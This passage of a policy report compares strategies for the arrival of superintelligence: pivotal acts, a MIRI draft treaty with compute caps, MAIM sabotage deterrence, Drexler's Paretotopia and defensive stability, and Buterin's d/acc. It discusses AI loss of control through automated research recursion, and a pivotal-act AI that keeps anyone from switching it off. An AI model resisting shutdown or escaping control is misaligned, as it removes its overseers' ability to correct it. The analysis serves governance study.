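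Critch also argues that even if the world needs to reach a state in which nobody can build an uncontrolled superintelligence, it does not follow that one team must bring this about with one AI. Many people could contribute, with some demonstrating the danger, others improving the monitoring of chips, and governments using both to regulate. A defender of pivotal acts would answer that this process is too slow, or that its parts won't add up to an end of the acute risk period. That answer depends on how much time there is, and it does not show that a single act is the only way.

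Even a successful pivotal act might buy less time than its planners expect. The people who control the surviving AI would have no outside rivals to fear, but they could still fear one another. A faction that expects to lose control next year has reason to launch its preferred superintelligence this year, and that threat would give the fifty researchers a deadline.

### The same mandate by agreement

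A treaty is the most obvious way for many parties to stop dangerous projects together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team and share Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but they want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries that did not bind anyone else would last perhaps a couple of years.

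The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or do anything that materially advances its development. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some leading open models in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

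To prevent cheating, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in a monitored facility. At a realistic but optimistic pace, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside such a facility, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

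These numbers hold only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the hidden cluster could train it in a week. Their plan therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They dislike this part of the plan, and it is also the hardest to verify, since a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

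Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow much more AI development. He proposes capping the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, which no system had reached when he wrote in March 2025. He would also cap the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips, so that AI cannot think and act too fast for people to oversee. Chips could enforce much of this by working only while a regulator regularly renews their permission.

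These caps would prohibit superintelligence. Aguirre treats AGI separately because he doubts that any but a very low cap would prevent it. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. A developer of such a system would need approval of its safety plan before training. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level, and include a kill switch that nobody can remove. It would also be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Aguirre hopes that companies will then build tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

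| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP; above 10²³ for further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Oversight below the ban | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP | Reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP; licences that depend on risk |
| Running models | Monitoring of large clusters, with no fixed speed cap | At most 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
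| Research | Ban or supervision for work that advances general AI or weakens verification | No general ban, but a ban on developing intrinsically unsafe systems |
| AGI | Halt before AI can automate AI research | Allowed only with strong safety guarantees |
| Permitted uses | Existing models and specialized AI, such as medical tools and self-driving cars | "Tool AI" under human control, including powerful general systems with little autonomy |

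Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher, and the threefold annual improvement would close that gap in a little over six years. He expects regulators to lower the cap as methods improve. He also concedes that the cap would not be useful for long if frontier AI gained efficiency as quickly as image recognition did, with the computation needed for a given performance falling by a factor of 2.5 each year. The MIRI draft is more likely to hold for decades, if states can enforce it, because it also restricts the research behind these improvements.

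The treaty ban has its own weakness because it mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once running models can do that, inspectors will have to check what people use them for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. They warn that this would be harder and might become impossible, so every more capable model released before a treaty makes their plan less adequate.

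Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres. Any party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could act, even against a country that never signed, but could not use the threat as a pretext for conquest or regime change. This resembles MAIM, the deterrence regime Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the parties would agree in advance on what justifies an attack.

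The draft treaty's official procedures would be weakest in a dispute between its two founding powers, the United States and China, whose compliance matters most. They are the only initial members of its executive council, which acts by consensus even when approving a surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services watching the other, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

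### The day after the last rival stops

A pivotal act leaves one group with an AI that has just overpowered every competing project. The mandate has no rule about what the group may do with that AI next. This report labels the mandate "silent" on war, engineered pandemics and permanent dictatorship, including dictatorship by the group itself. A nuclear-armed state that lost its AI industry would probably still have its weapons and might regard the act as an attack.

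The effect of the act may also be temporary, because people can manufacture new chips and the knowledge of how to train AI would survive. Unless the period of safety is long enough to solve alignment, the system has to keep watching for new projects and prevent anyone from switching it off. It would then resemble the night watchman, but without a treaty limiting its powers.

A treaty ban leaves ordinary states in charge, with their disputes unresolved, and existing AI in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit they propose by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those whose weights are already public. They acknowledge that AI could cause mass unemployment, help terrorists make biological weapons or strengthen police states, but they think humanity could probably survive these harms. They suggest that world leaders might require progress on such problems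 before lifting the ban. That would give governments a reason to work on them, though the draft does not oblige anyone to do so while the ban lasts.

Aguirre expects even AI below his caps to help people make weapons, impersonate others at scale, displace workers and manipulate users. His remedies include limits on releasing powerful models, laws against impersonation and some form of basic income. Across the whole essay, he would therefore prohibit more than the caps alone do. He is not sure that these remedies will suffice, and answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage such tools.

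Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the ban, so either could prolong it for its own advantage. Either could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues also admit that leaders might come to suspect that a covert project is close to success, and would then have to choose between trusting the ban and racing to build superintelligence first.

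## Mutual deterrence: preventing any one state's bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and, without reliable inspections, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Their alternative, MAIM, relies on the threat of sabotage and can begin without a treaty. They think the major powers are already in this standoff, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend, but that states will have to work to keep it stable.

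The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply. But MAIM threatens action before the feared AI exists, rather than a response after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Monopoly and loss of control

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would match about a million human researchers. Even if overall AI progress were only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

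Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could pull far ahead, since China trailed the United States by only about six months when they wrote. But if the leader's progress sped up tenfold, after six months the rival would be about five years behind at the old pace. A rival that could steal the new models would not fall so far behind, and Wildeford and Delaney think China probably could steal them.

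Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent both a strategic monopoly and a loss of control, and the same recursion could lead to either. A monopoly depends on how far one state is ahead of the others, while loss of control depends on how capable a system is and how well its makers can restrain it. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM and counts stealing a rival's model as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But the theft also leaves two states with a system that neither may be able to control. If both ran recursions at the same speed, neither would gain a monopoly, but either recursion could end in a loss of control.

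Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control with present safeguards. They would like governments to accept no more than about a three-in-a-million risk of that outcome, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that leaders afraid of losing a race would accept a risk above 10 per cent.

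The danger of monopoly is more disputed, because it assumes that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views of what makes the race dangerous. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that even AGI could not make a disarming first strike reliable, because an attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move launchers at random or smuggle a bomb into a port. If Fearon is right, nuclear powers have much less reason to fear a monopoly, but they still have reason to fear a loss of control. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do. A mistaken fear of monopoly could therefore still start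 a war.

### The ladder and what keeps it steady

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, beginning with the mildest:

- spying on AI developers
- covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly degrading its training
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

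Both sides need to know this escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. Data centres should be built far from cities, as missile silos were, to protect civilians. Inspections would help a rival tell a recursion from a consumer chatbot. AI inspectors might eventually do this on site and protect a facility's secrets by reporting only whether it complies.

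Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres. They take the idea from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other. They estimate that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, but they warn that even a rumour of it could alarm a rival. MAIM therefore prohibits burying data centres, even though doing so harms nobody directly, because it weakens the threat that restrains the state.

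### A different list for terrorists

The nonproliferation part of the strategy covers small pariah states as well as terrorists. It forbids acts such as smuggling chips or leaking model weights to them, which have little to do with world domination. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With AI's help, a similar group might make a weapon that spreads by itself.

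To prevent this, governments would license the sale and resale of advanced chips, and the chips could shut down if they detected they were in the wrong country. AI companies would verify customers before giving them access to risky biological knowledge. States would also agree never to allow the release of the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about biology and critical infrastructure, where they think attackers have the advantage because vaccines take time to develop and power and water systems may run on unpatched software for years.

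The two parts of the strategy together require AI companies to keep out terrorists and stop employees who would leak models on principle, yet remain vulnerable to a superpower's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping out the spies as well could take years, drive away foreign researchers and make sabotage more likely. A ban on theft between superpowers is therefore labeled "rejected". The compromise may be hard to maintain, because a government that steals a model also has to guard its copy from terrorists.

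### What state B would have to know

Suppose state A uses thousands of AI systems to design their successors, in data centres that also run ordinary services. State B has to notice this, work out what it means and choose a response, possibly while A's lead grows every week.

B can watch A's construction, power use and chip purchases. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that these are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm may leave no trace visible to satellites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. B could miss a similar advance, or conclude that chips meant for a national cloud service are part of a bid for dominance. Spying would fill some of the gaps, but A may see it as an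 attempt to steal its lead, and A could plant false evidence that its work is going badly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by giving states a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* objects that this is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Without them, it must threaten assets unrelated to the project, which is closer to blackmail. Ordinary spying would avoid this problem if it gave the state enough information at the start. That seems plausible when security at most AI companies is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but companies could improve it.

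Even a well-informed B must decide when AI that helps researchers has become AI that replaces them. A can automate the work gradually, so that no single step clearly justifies an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A could also start a recursion without aiming for one, because a model that gets better at programming in general will probably get better at AI research. A's own developers may not know what their next model can do, and B has to estimate this from abroad.

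Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But a national power cut is obvious once it happens, and the United States can decide afterwards whether it was severe enough to justify that response. B would have to act before the harm occurs, in response to research that A can describe as ordinary software development. The regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose could narrow the disagreement but would not remove it.

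B may also have very little time. The MIRI essay says a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that states could agree on an earlier line if that proves wrong. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could more easily detect when a state crossed such a line, but it would forbid much of the AI that governments want, and MAIM would then closely resemble the treaty ban.

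### Would sabotage work?

Even if B is certain about what A is doing, B still has to stop A. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model, so covert tampering may only delay A. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He admits that the sample is limited.

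More violent measures by B might achieve more, but A could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. If A doubts that B would take that risk, the threat of more violent measures won't deter A.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a state from seeking dominance. If state A halts its project, it loses essentially what it would lose if state B sabotaged the project, so it might as well try. For example, if A values dominance at 100 times the cost of the project and sabotage only wrecks the project, the attempt is worth making on average unless sabotage succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. A cautious leader might still decide against it, and so should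 one who expects to lose control of the AI. B could try to deter A more strongly by threatening its other assets, but that would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would keep going against such opposition. Even if it did, they argue, the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods than a recursion. This fallback is weaker than the original claim, since the threat would make a bid for dominance slower and more expensive without preventing it.

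They also argue that sabotage can deter A even if A never learns who was responsible. That may be true of the general risk of sabotage. But they also want early attacks to warn A that it has crossed a line, which won't work if A blames the failures on faulty chips.

### The incentive to strike early

Arnold describes how fear could reinforce itself, with each state expecting its rival to attack once superintelligence is in sight and concluding that the only safe course is to attack before then. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but deny that MAIM creates it. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give a frightened government options short of war.

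Mueller offers a reason to expect less violence. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. It would then have strong reason to spy on those companies but little to attack them physically.

MAIM's advice against fortification is a policy that states can refuse, so the reply that MAIM only describes an existing danger does not cover it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite, which is to make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter weapons that rivals develop with AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war. Drexler's defensive stability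 likewise relies on strong defences.

Making a data centre resilient gives a nervous rival less hope that an early strike would succeed, but it also makes the centre harder to disable if its operators are losing control of their AI. Whether to do so depends partly on which of these dangers seems greater.

### Why rivals might prefer not to race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could avoid this standoff because no informed government should want to race. They accept the assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these assumptions also imply three dangers for the state that races. A rival has good reason to attack the project. An AI that can defeat a superpower's army can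 also destroy the state that built it if that state loses control. And the people who do control it would hold so much power at home that elections and courts could hardly restrain them.

A state would have to escape all three dangers to benefit from winning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. These illustrative payoffs for one state show the difference, with higher numbers being better.

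| | The other holds back | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in the payoff for racing alone. If the other state holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* in either game. Racing is worth 1 + 3*q* in the prisoner's dilemma, which is always more. In the trust dilemma it is worth 1 + *q*, so holding back is better once *q* exceeds one half. Inspections can therefore end the race in the trust dilemma without changing what either state wants, as long as they make each state confident enough that the other will hold back.

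If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the racing game described earlier, in which the winner takes control of all AI development, becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe exceeds one half. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they also count war and the loss of democracy among the harms of racing.

Their argument is weaker when applied to the leaders who would decide whether to race. Unchecked power at home is a disaster for citizens, but a president or party secretary might welcome it. A leader who also feels sure of controlling the AI would most prefer to race while the rival holds back, which puts that leader in a prisoner's dilemma.

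Inspections would also depend on telling a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, and how easy that would be is disputed. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easy and that such a project would stand apart from the rest of the economy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to see secrets that no state wants to share. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware. Both views could be partly right, since a huge dedicated project would be easier to spot than a military use of an ordinary model. But if recursive self-improvement can grow out of ordinary software work, even the huge project may be hard to recognize until late.

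### Putting the off-switch in many hands

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would combine the threats with a joint institution. States would move most advanced AI chips into a few remote facilities, where the institution would develop AI and monitor its use. A large minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the facilities off remotely. States able to destroy the facilities would also keep that ability in case somebody captured the institution.

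The proposal addresses a problem that MAIM leaves unsolved. Even states with equally capable AI would compete to automate their economies, armies and governments faster, and the more cautious ones could fall behind. The institution is also meant to make domestic tyranny less likely by easing that competition.

The low threshold for a shutdown gives smaller countries real influence, but it would also let a bloc threaten to shut down everyone else's AI to extract concessions. The leading state would have to give up much of its advantage before it knew whether the institution worked. To encourage states to join, other states would announce in advance what would make them intervene against AI projects outside the institution. That brings back the incentive to strike early during the years it takes to build the institution.

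### What deterrence does not forbid

The labels below apply to the original strategy, without the joint institution.

| Act or outcome | MAIM | Nonproliferation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid for strategic monopoly | Stated | Silent |
| Loss of control in automated AI research | Stated | Stated, through safeguards |
| Fortifying data centres | Stated | Silent |
| Dangerous AI in terrorists' hands | Implied | Stated |
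| Theft of a model by a rival superpower | Rejected | Rejected |
| Conventional invasion | Silent | Silent |
| Domestic tyranny | Silent | Silent |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | Silent | Silent |
| Slow lock-in | Silent | Silent |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But a government that uses AI only to watch its own citizens does not threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has no reason under MAIM to intervene. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing covers tyranny that grows out of a superintelligence project, but a dictator may be able to entrench his rule with much less capable AI.

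Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose experiences might matter morally, are in a similar position. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI rights among the questions a strategy must address, but how a state treats its AI rarely endangers anyone abroad.

Sabotage has no obvious target when lock-in happens slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way of losing control in which companies and armies hand decisions to AI one at a time, because each step saves money or effort, until nobody can take those decisions back. Military rivalry could speed this up, since a state that removed AI from its forces would fear defeat.

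Deterrence could itself cause lock-in. Wildeford and Delaney worry that MAIM would preserve the current balance of power and end any chance of using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. MAIM would also rule out a night watchman built by one country alone, because rivals would see the project as a bid for monopoly.

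## Defensive stability and Paretotopia: making aggression futile or unprofitable

Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's bid for dominance, but this does little to make dominance less attractive. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives two separate reasons states could lose interest in it. In his case for Paretotopia, he argues that abundance would make seizing a rival's share not worth the risk. He also argues, in his case for defensive stability, that good enough defences would make aggression fail however much the aggressor wanted to win.

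### What a grab is worth

Drexler made the argument about wealth in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in a 2024 essay of the same name. He begins with two parties that each hold half of a fixed quantity of resources, so one can gain only at the other's expense. Growth of 50 per cent changes little, because a party that takes 90 per cent of the new total leaves the other much poorer than before. But after 1,000-fold growth, the party left with 10 per cent has 200 times what it started with.

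He measures value by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same to its owner. His assumptions are nearly enough to calculate how likely a grab must be to succeed before it is worth attempting, though he doesn't do so himself. Suppose two parties hold 0.5 units each. After 1,000-fold growth, an equal split gives each of them 500 units, a gain of ln(500/0.5) = ln 1,000 = 6.91. Taking everything gives a gain of ln(1,000/0.5) = 7.60. If a failed grab leaves the grabber with its present holdings, a gain of zero, then a grab that succeeds with probability *p* is worth attempting only when 7.60*p* is greater than 6.91, so the grabber has to be about 91 per cent sure of success.

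The table gives the same calculation for slower growth, and for a party that values every unit of resources equally.

| Growth and type of utility | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking everything | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent, logarithmic | 0.41 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 1,000-fold, logarithmic | 6.91 | 7.60 | 91% |
| 50 per cent, linear | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% |
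| 1,000-fold, linear | 499.5 | 999.5 | 50% |

Drexler acknowledges that the argument works only if leaders foresee the whole expansion and make one decision about it. Seventeen successive expansions of 50 per cent also multiply wealth about a thousandfold, but a party that treated each as a separate contest would face the 37 per cent threshold every time. Drexler gives 3.5 per cent a year as typical growth for the world economy. At that rate, 50 per cent growth takes about 12 years and thousandfold growth takes about 200, so no government has ever had to plan for thousandfold growth.

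The threshold also depends on what happens to a party that tries and fails. If the resulting war left it with a thousandth of its present holdings, it would need a 95 per cent chance of success. If the victors gave it a tenth of the new total, 70 per cent would be enough. Victors in a very rich world would sacrifice little by being generous, so abundance could make a failed grab less frightening.

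Abundance could also weaken resistance to greedy demands. Suppose one party demands 90 per cent of the thousandfold total. The other can accept the remaining 10 per cent, a gain of 5.30 in logarithmic utility, or fight for an equal split, a gain of 6.91. If defeat would leave it with only its present holdings, it should give in unless it is at least 77 per cent sure of winning. Drexler expects greed to provoke opposition, and it often does because people will accept a loss to punish an unfair offer, though logarithmic utility alone gives them little reason to.

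### Wants that abundance does not satisfy

Logarithmic utility understates the strength of Drexler's argument. It treats doubling $100 million as equal to doubling $100,000, but he points out that most people would care far more about the second. For them, the true threshold is higher than 91 per cent. He adds that some desires can be fully satisfied and that information goods, such as software, can be shared without anyone losing them.

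Other flaws weaken his argument. A party whose goals scale with resources, such as a movement that wants to settle as many planets as possible, is closer to the linear rows of the table. It would attempt a grab at any odds better than even, no matter how rich it would be otherwise.

Status is also hard to share. Drexler suggests that growth could end poverty and leave everyone's rank intact, with billionaires building starships and the poor owning orbital spacecraft. This would satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want a higher one. He concedes that a desire for power over others "remains problematic". In the talk he predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of abundance. That may be true of the fish and the gas, but people value some territory because it is sacred, as in Jerusalem, or because their nation feels humiliated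 without it, and growth cannot create more of that territory.

A state may want everything because it fears what its rival would do with half. If resources grow a thousandfold and are split equally, each side has a thousand times the means to make weapons. Drexler responds with his second argument, that unequal or growing wealth need not threaten anyone if defences are good enough.

### Defences that a rival can inspect

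A security dilemma arises when each side builds weapons for its own defence, the weapons look aggressive to the other side, and both keep building. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) takes its analysis of the dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

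If attack has the advantage, even a state with no aggressive aims may feel safer striking first. If offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a peaceful state can't arm itself without causing alarm, and an aggressor can pass off its preparations as self-defence. The most dangerous world has both problems. Drexler thinks advanced AI could move states towards the opposite condition, in which defence has the advantage and everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

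In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) argues that with AI running design and manufacturing, states could deploy defences on a vastly larger scale than the forces they have to stop. He objects that talk of "defense-dominant technologies" assumes offensive and defensive weapons exist in similar numbers. His argument does not require each defensive weapon to beat the offensive weapon it faces. For example, if an interceptor works one time in five, twenty of them would all miss a missile only about 1 per cent of the time, provided their failures were independent. But an aggressor with the same factories could build twenty times as many missiles, so greater numbers would help the defender only if something limited the attacker's production.

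Rivals would have to check that limit without revealing all their secrets to one another. To make this possible, Drexler proposes structured transparency (the subject of his 2024 essay *Security without dystopia*), in which technical tools and agreed rules control what each observer can learn. A monitoring system might filter the questions inspectors ask, limit their number, or black out part of the answer. AI could search the raw data for signs of particular threats, such as bioterrorism or rogue AI, and report nothing else. A state might then prove that a factory makes no long-range missiles without revealing how its interceptors work. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches on LessWrong, relies on the similar idea that parties could entrust a secure AI intermediary with information too sensitive to show each other.

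These systems need trustworthy software, since a compromised monitor could hide a weapons programme or leak the secrets it was meant to guard. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, expects the necessary capabilities to arrive in roughly this order:

1. provably secure software
2. structured transparency
3. enormous manufacturing capacity
4. rapid design and deployment of new systems on a large scale
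5. overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons.

The weapons that are supposed to keep the peace would be built last, and states could use the new factories to make offensive weapons in the meantime. Drexler accepts this and proposes a "late pivot", in which states keep competing for now while planning how to cooperate, partly through unofficial talks between experts. They would convert their arms industries to defence when the danger becomes plain. Defence contractors and intelligence agencies would keep their work, so they would have less reason to resist the conversion. He thinks it might take years, or only months if AI develops fast.

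Until then, Drexler relies on uncertainty to discourage aggression. No state can be confident of winning an AI arms race, partly because it doesn't know what its rivals have invented or stolen. But this restraint would disappear if one side became confident of victory. Drexler warns that the side expecting to lose might turn to nuclear weapons. It could explode one offshore at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroyed data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone.

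The proposal also assumes that people can steer very capable AI. Drexler describes superintelligence as a resource, a wide range of services that carry out tasks within limits of time and computation. If the AI running the interceptors and inspections had its own aims, the network would threaten both sides.

### Why 95 points each may not keep the peace

Drexler illustrates the choice facing two great powers with a payoff matrix. In each cell, state A's payoff comes first.

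| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

He writes that states with mutual confidence, making informed and rational choices, would cooperate. His payoffs alone don't support that. If a state is certain its rival will cooperate, it gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating yields −100, while seeking domination too is worth about zero on average if each side is equally likely to win. Seeking domination is the better choice in both cases, so the matrix describes a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust would only make the rival easier to exploit.

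Defences make the payoff of 100 hard to get. Suppose a bid for domination succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ruins the bidder, for a payoff of −100. Its expected payoff is then 200*s* − 100, which is more than 95 only if *s* is above 97.5 per cent. Even defences that often fail would therefore deter a leader with exactly these payoffs.

However, a state may not want its survival to depend on a rival's calculation about whether to attack. To keep cooperating with a rival that was certain to attack, it would need defences that held slightly more than half the time, assuming it lost nothing in repelling the attack. If it suffered heavy losses even when its defences held, they would need to hold more often.

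The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler takes it from the Paretotopia argument, which he admits may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. If a leader valued victory at 200, an attack would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 65 per cent, and defences that were adequate against a merely greedy rival would no longer be enough.

Drexler thinks that states ignore the cooperative outcome mainly because they believe it is impossible. Even a government that recognized it was possible would have to overcome its own military institutions and its distrust of the other side. He therefore proposes coercive cooperation, in which a state that sees the benefits presses its rival to accept an arrangement good for both.

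Drexler prefers that the pressure come from warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish someone even though doing so would also harm oneself, and the target may not believe it. A warning describes what will happen anyway. State A could warn state B that a continued race might destroy either of them, and that A will naturally keep arming while B refuses to stop. Drexler would welcome B putting the same pressure on A, and he advises both against open confrontation.

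To B, this could look just like an arms race. Drexler says that under deep uncertainty, deterrence cannot be distinguished in practice from the pursuit of superiority. If B understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused, he would treat the refusal as a possible sign of hostility. But B might understand the proposal and still doubt the inspections, especially if A had designed them and had the better AI. A's military build-up would then seem to confirm B's doubts.

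### Defence without a central authority

Drexler's defences would belong mainly to states, whereas Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants as many people as possible to have defensive technology. He introduced defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the essay, he objects to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates the idea as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He thinks people should develop technology quickly, but favour technology that helps them defend themselves over technology that helps them do harm.

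Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus, and within a day people's pocket air testers can detect it. Open-source instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Good ventilation already slows the spread, and about 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers sound an alarm and stay at home when they test positive. The disease dies out within two months without a lockdown order, although in simulations it could have been five times worse than COVID-19.

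He also considers defence under central control, such as a scheme in which everyone wears a recording device, like the one Bostrom imagined. He objects that the centre itself often becomes the source of danger. His examples are the disputed possibility that government-funded research caused the COVID-19 pandemic and the World Health Organization's long refusal to accept that the virus was airborne. He doesn't expect a general halt to technology to last either, because whoever cheats most gains ground.

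*How powerful AI gets cheap* includes the objection that d/acc fails if too many people have AI that can design cheap weapons of mass destruction. The critic would rather keep force under government control and make the government harder to overthrow. The example of the 2042 epidemic doesn't resolve this, because air filters and masks have time to work only if the disease spreads slowly enough. An attacker could release several pathogens at once, or design one to evade the testers. Buterin would presumably reply that a government with a monopoly on such AI is also a potential attacker.

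The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, extends the case for dispersed power to AI systems themselves in the book chapter *Welcome New Players*. The chapter shares the worry that a bid to dominate the world with AI would provoke a first strike, and doubts that anyone could give a single ruling AI the right values. It proposes that many AI systems with different goals deal with one another, and with people, through voluntary exchange. Its precedent is the United States Constitution, which set institutions against one another because its framers could not count on good rulers. Secure computers and an "active shield of mutually watching watchers" would prevent anyone from taking by force what they couldn't get by trade.

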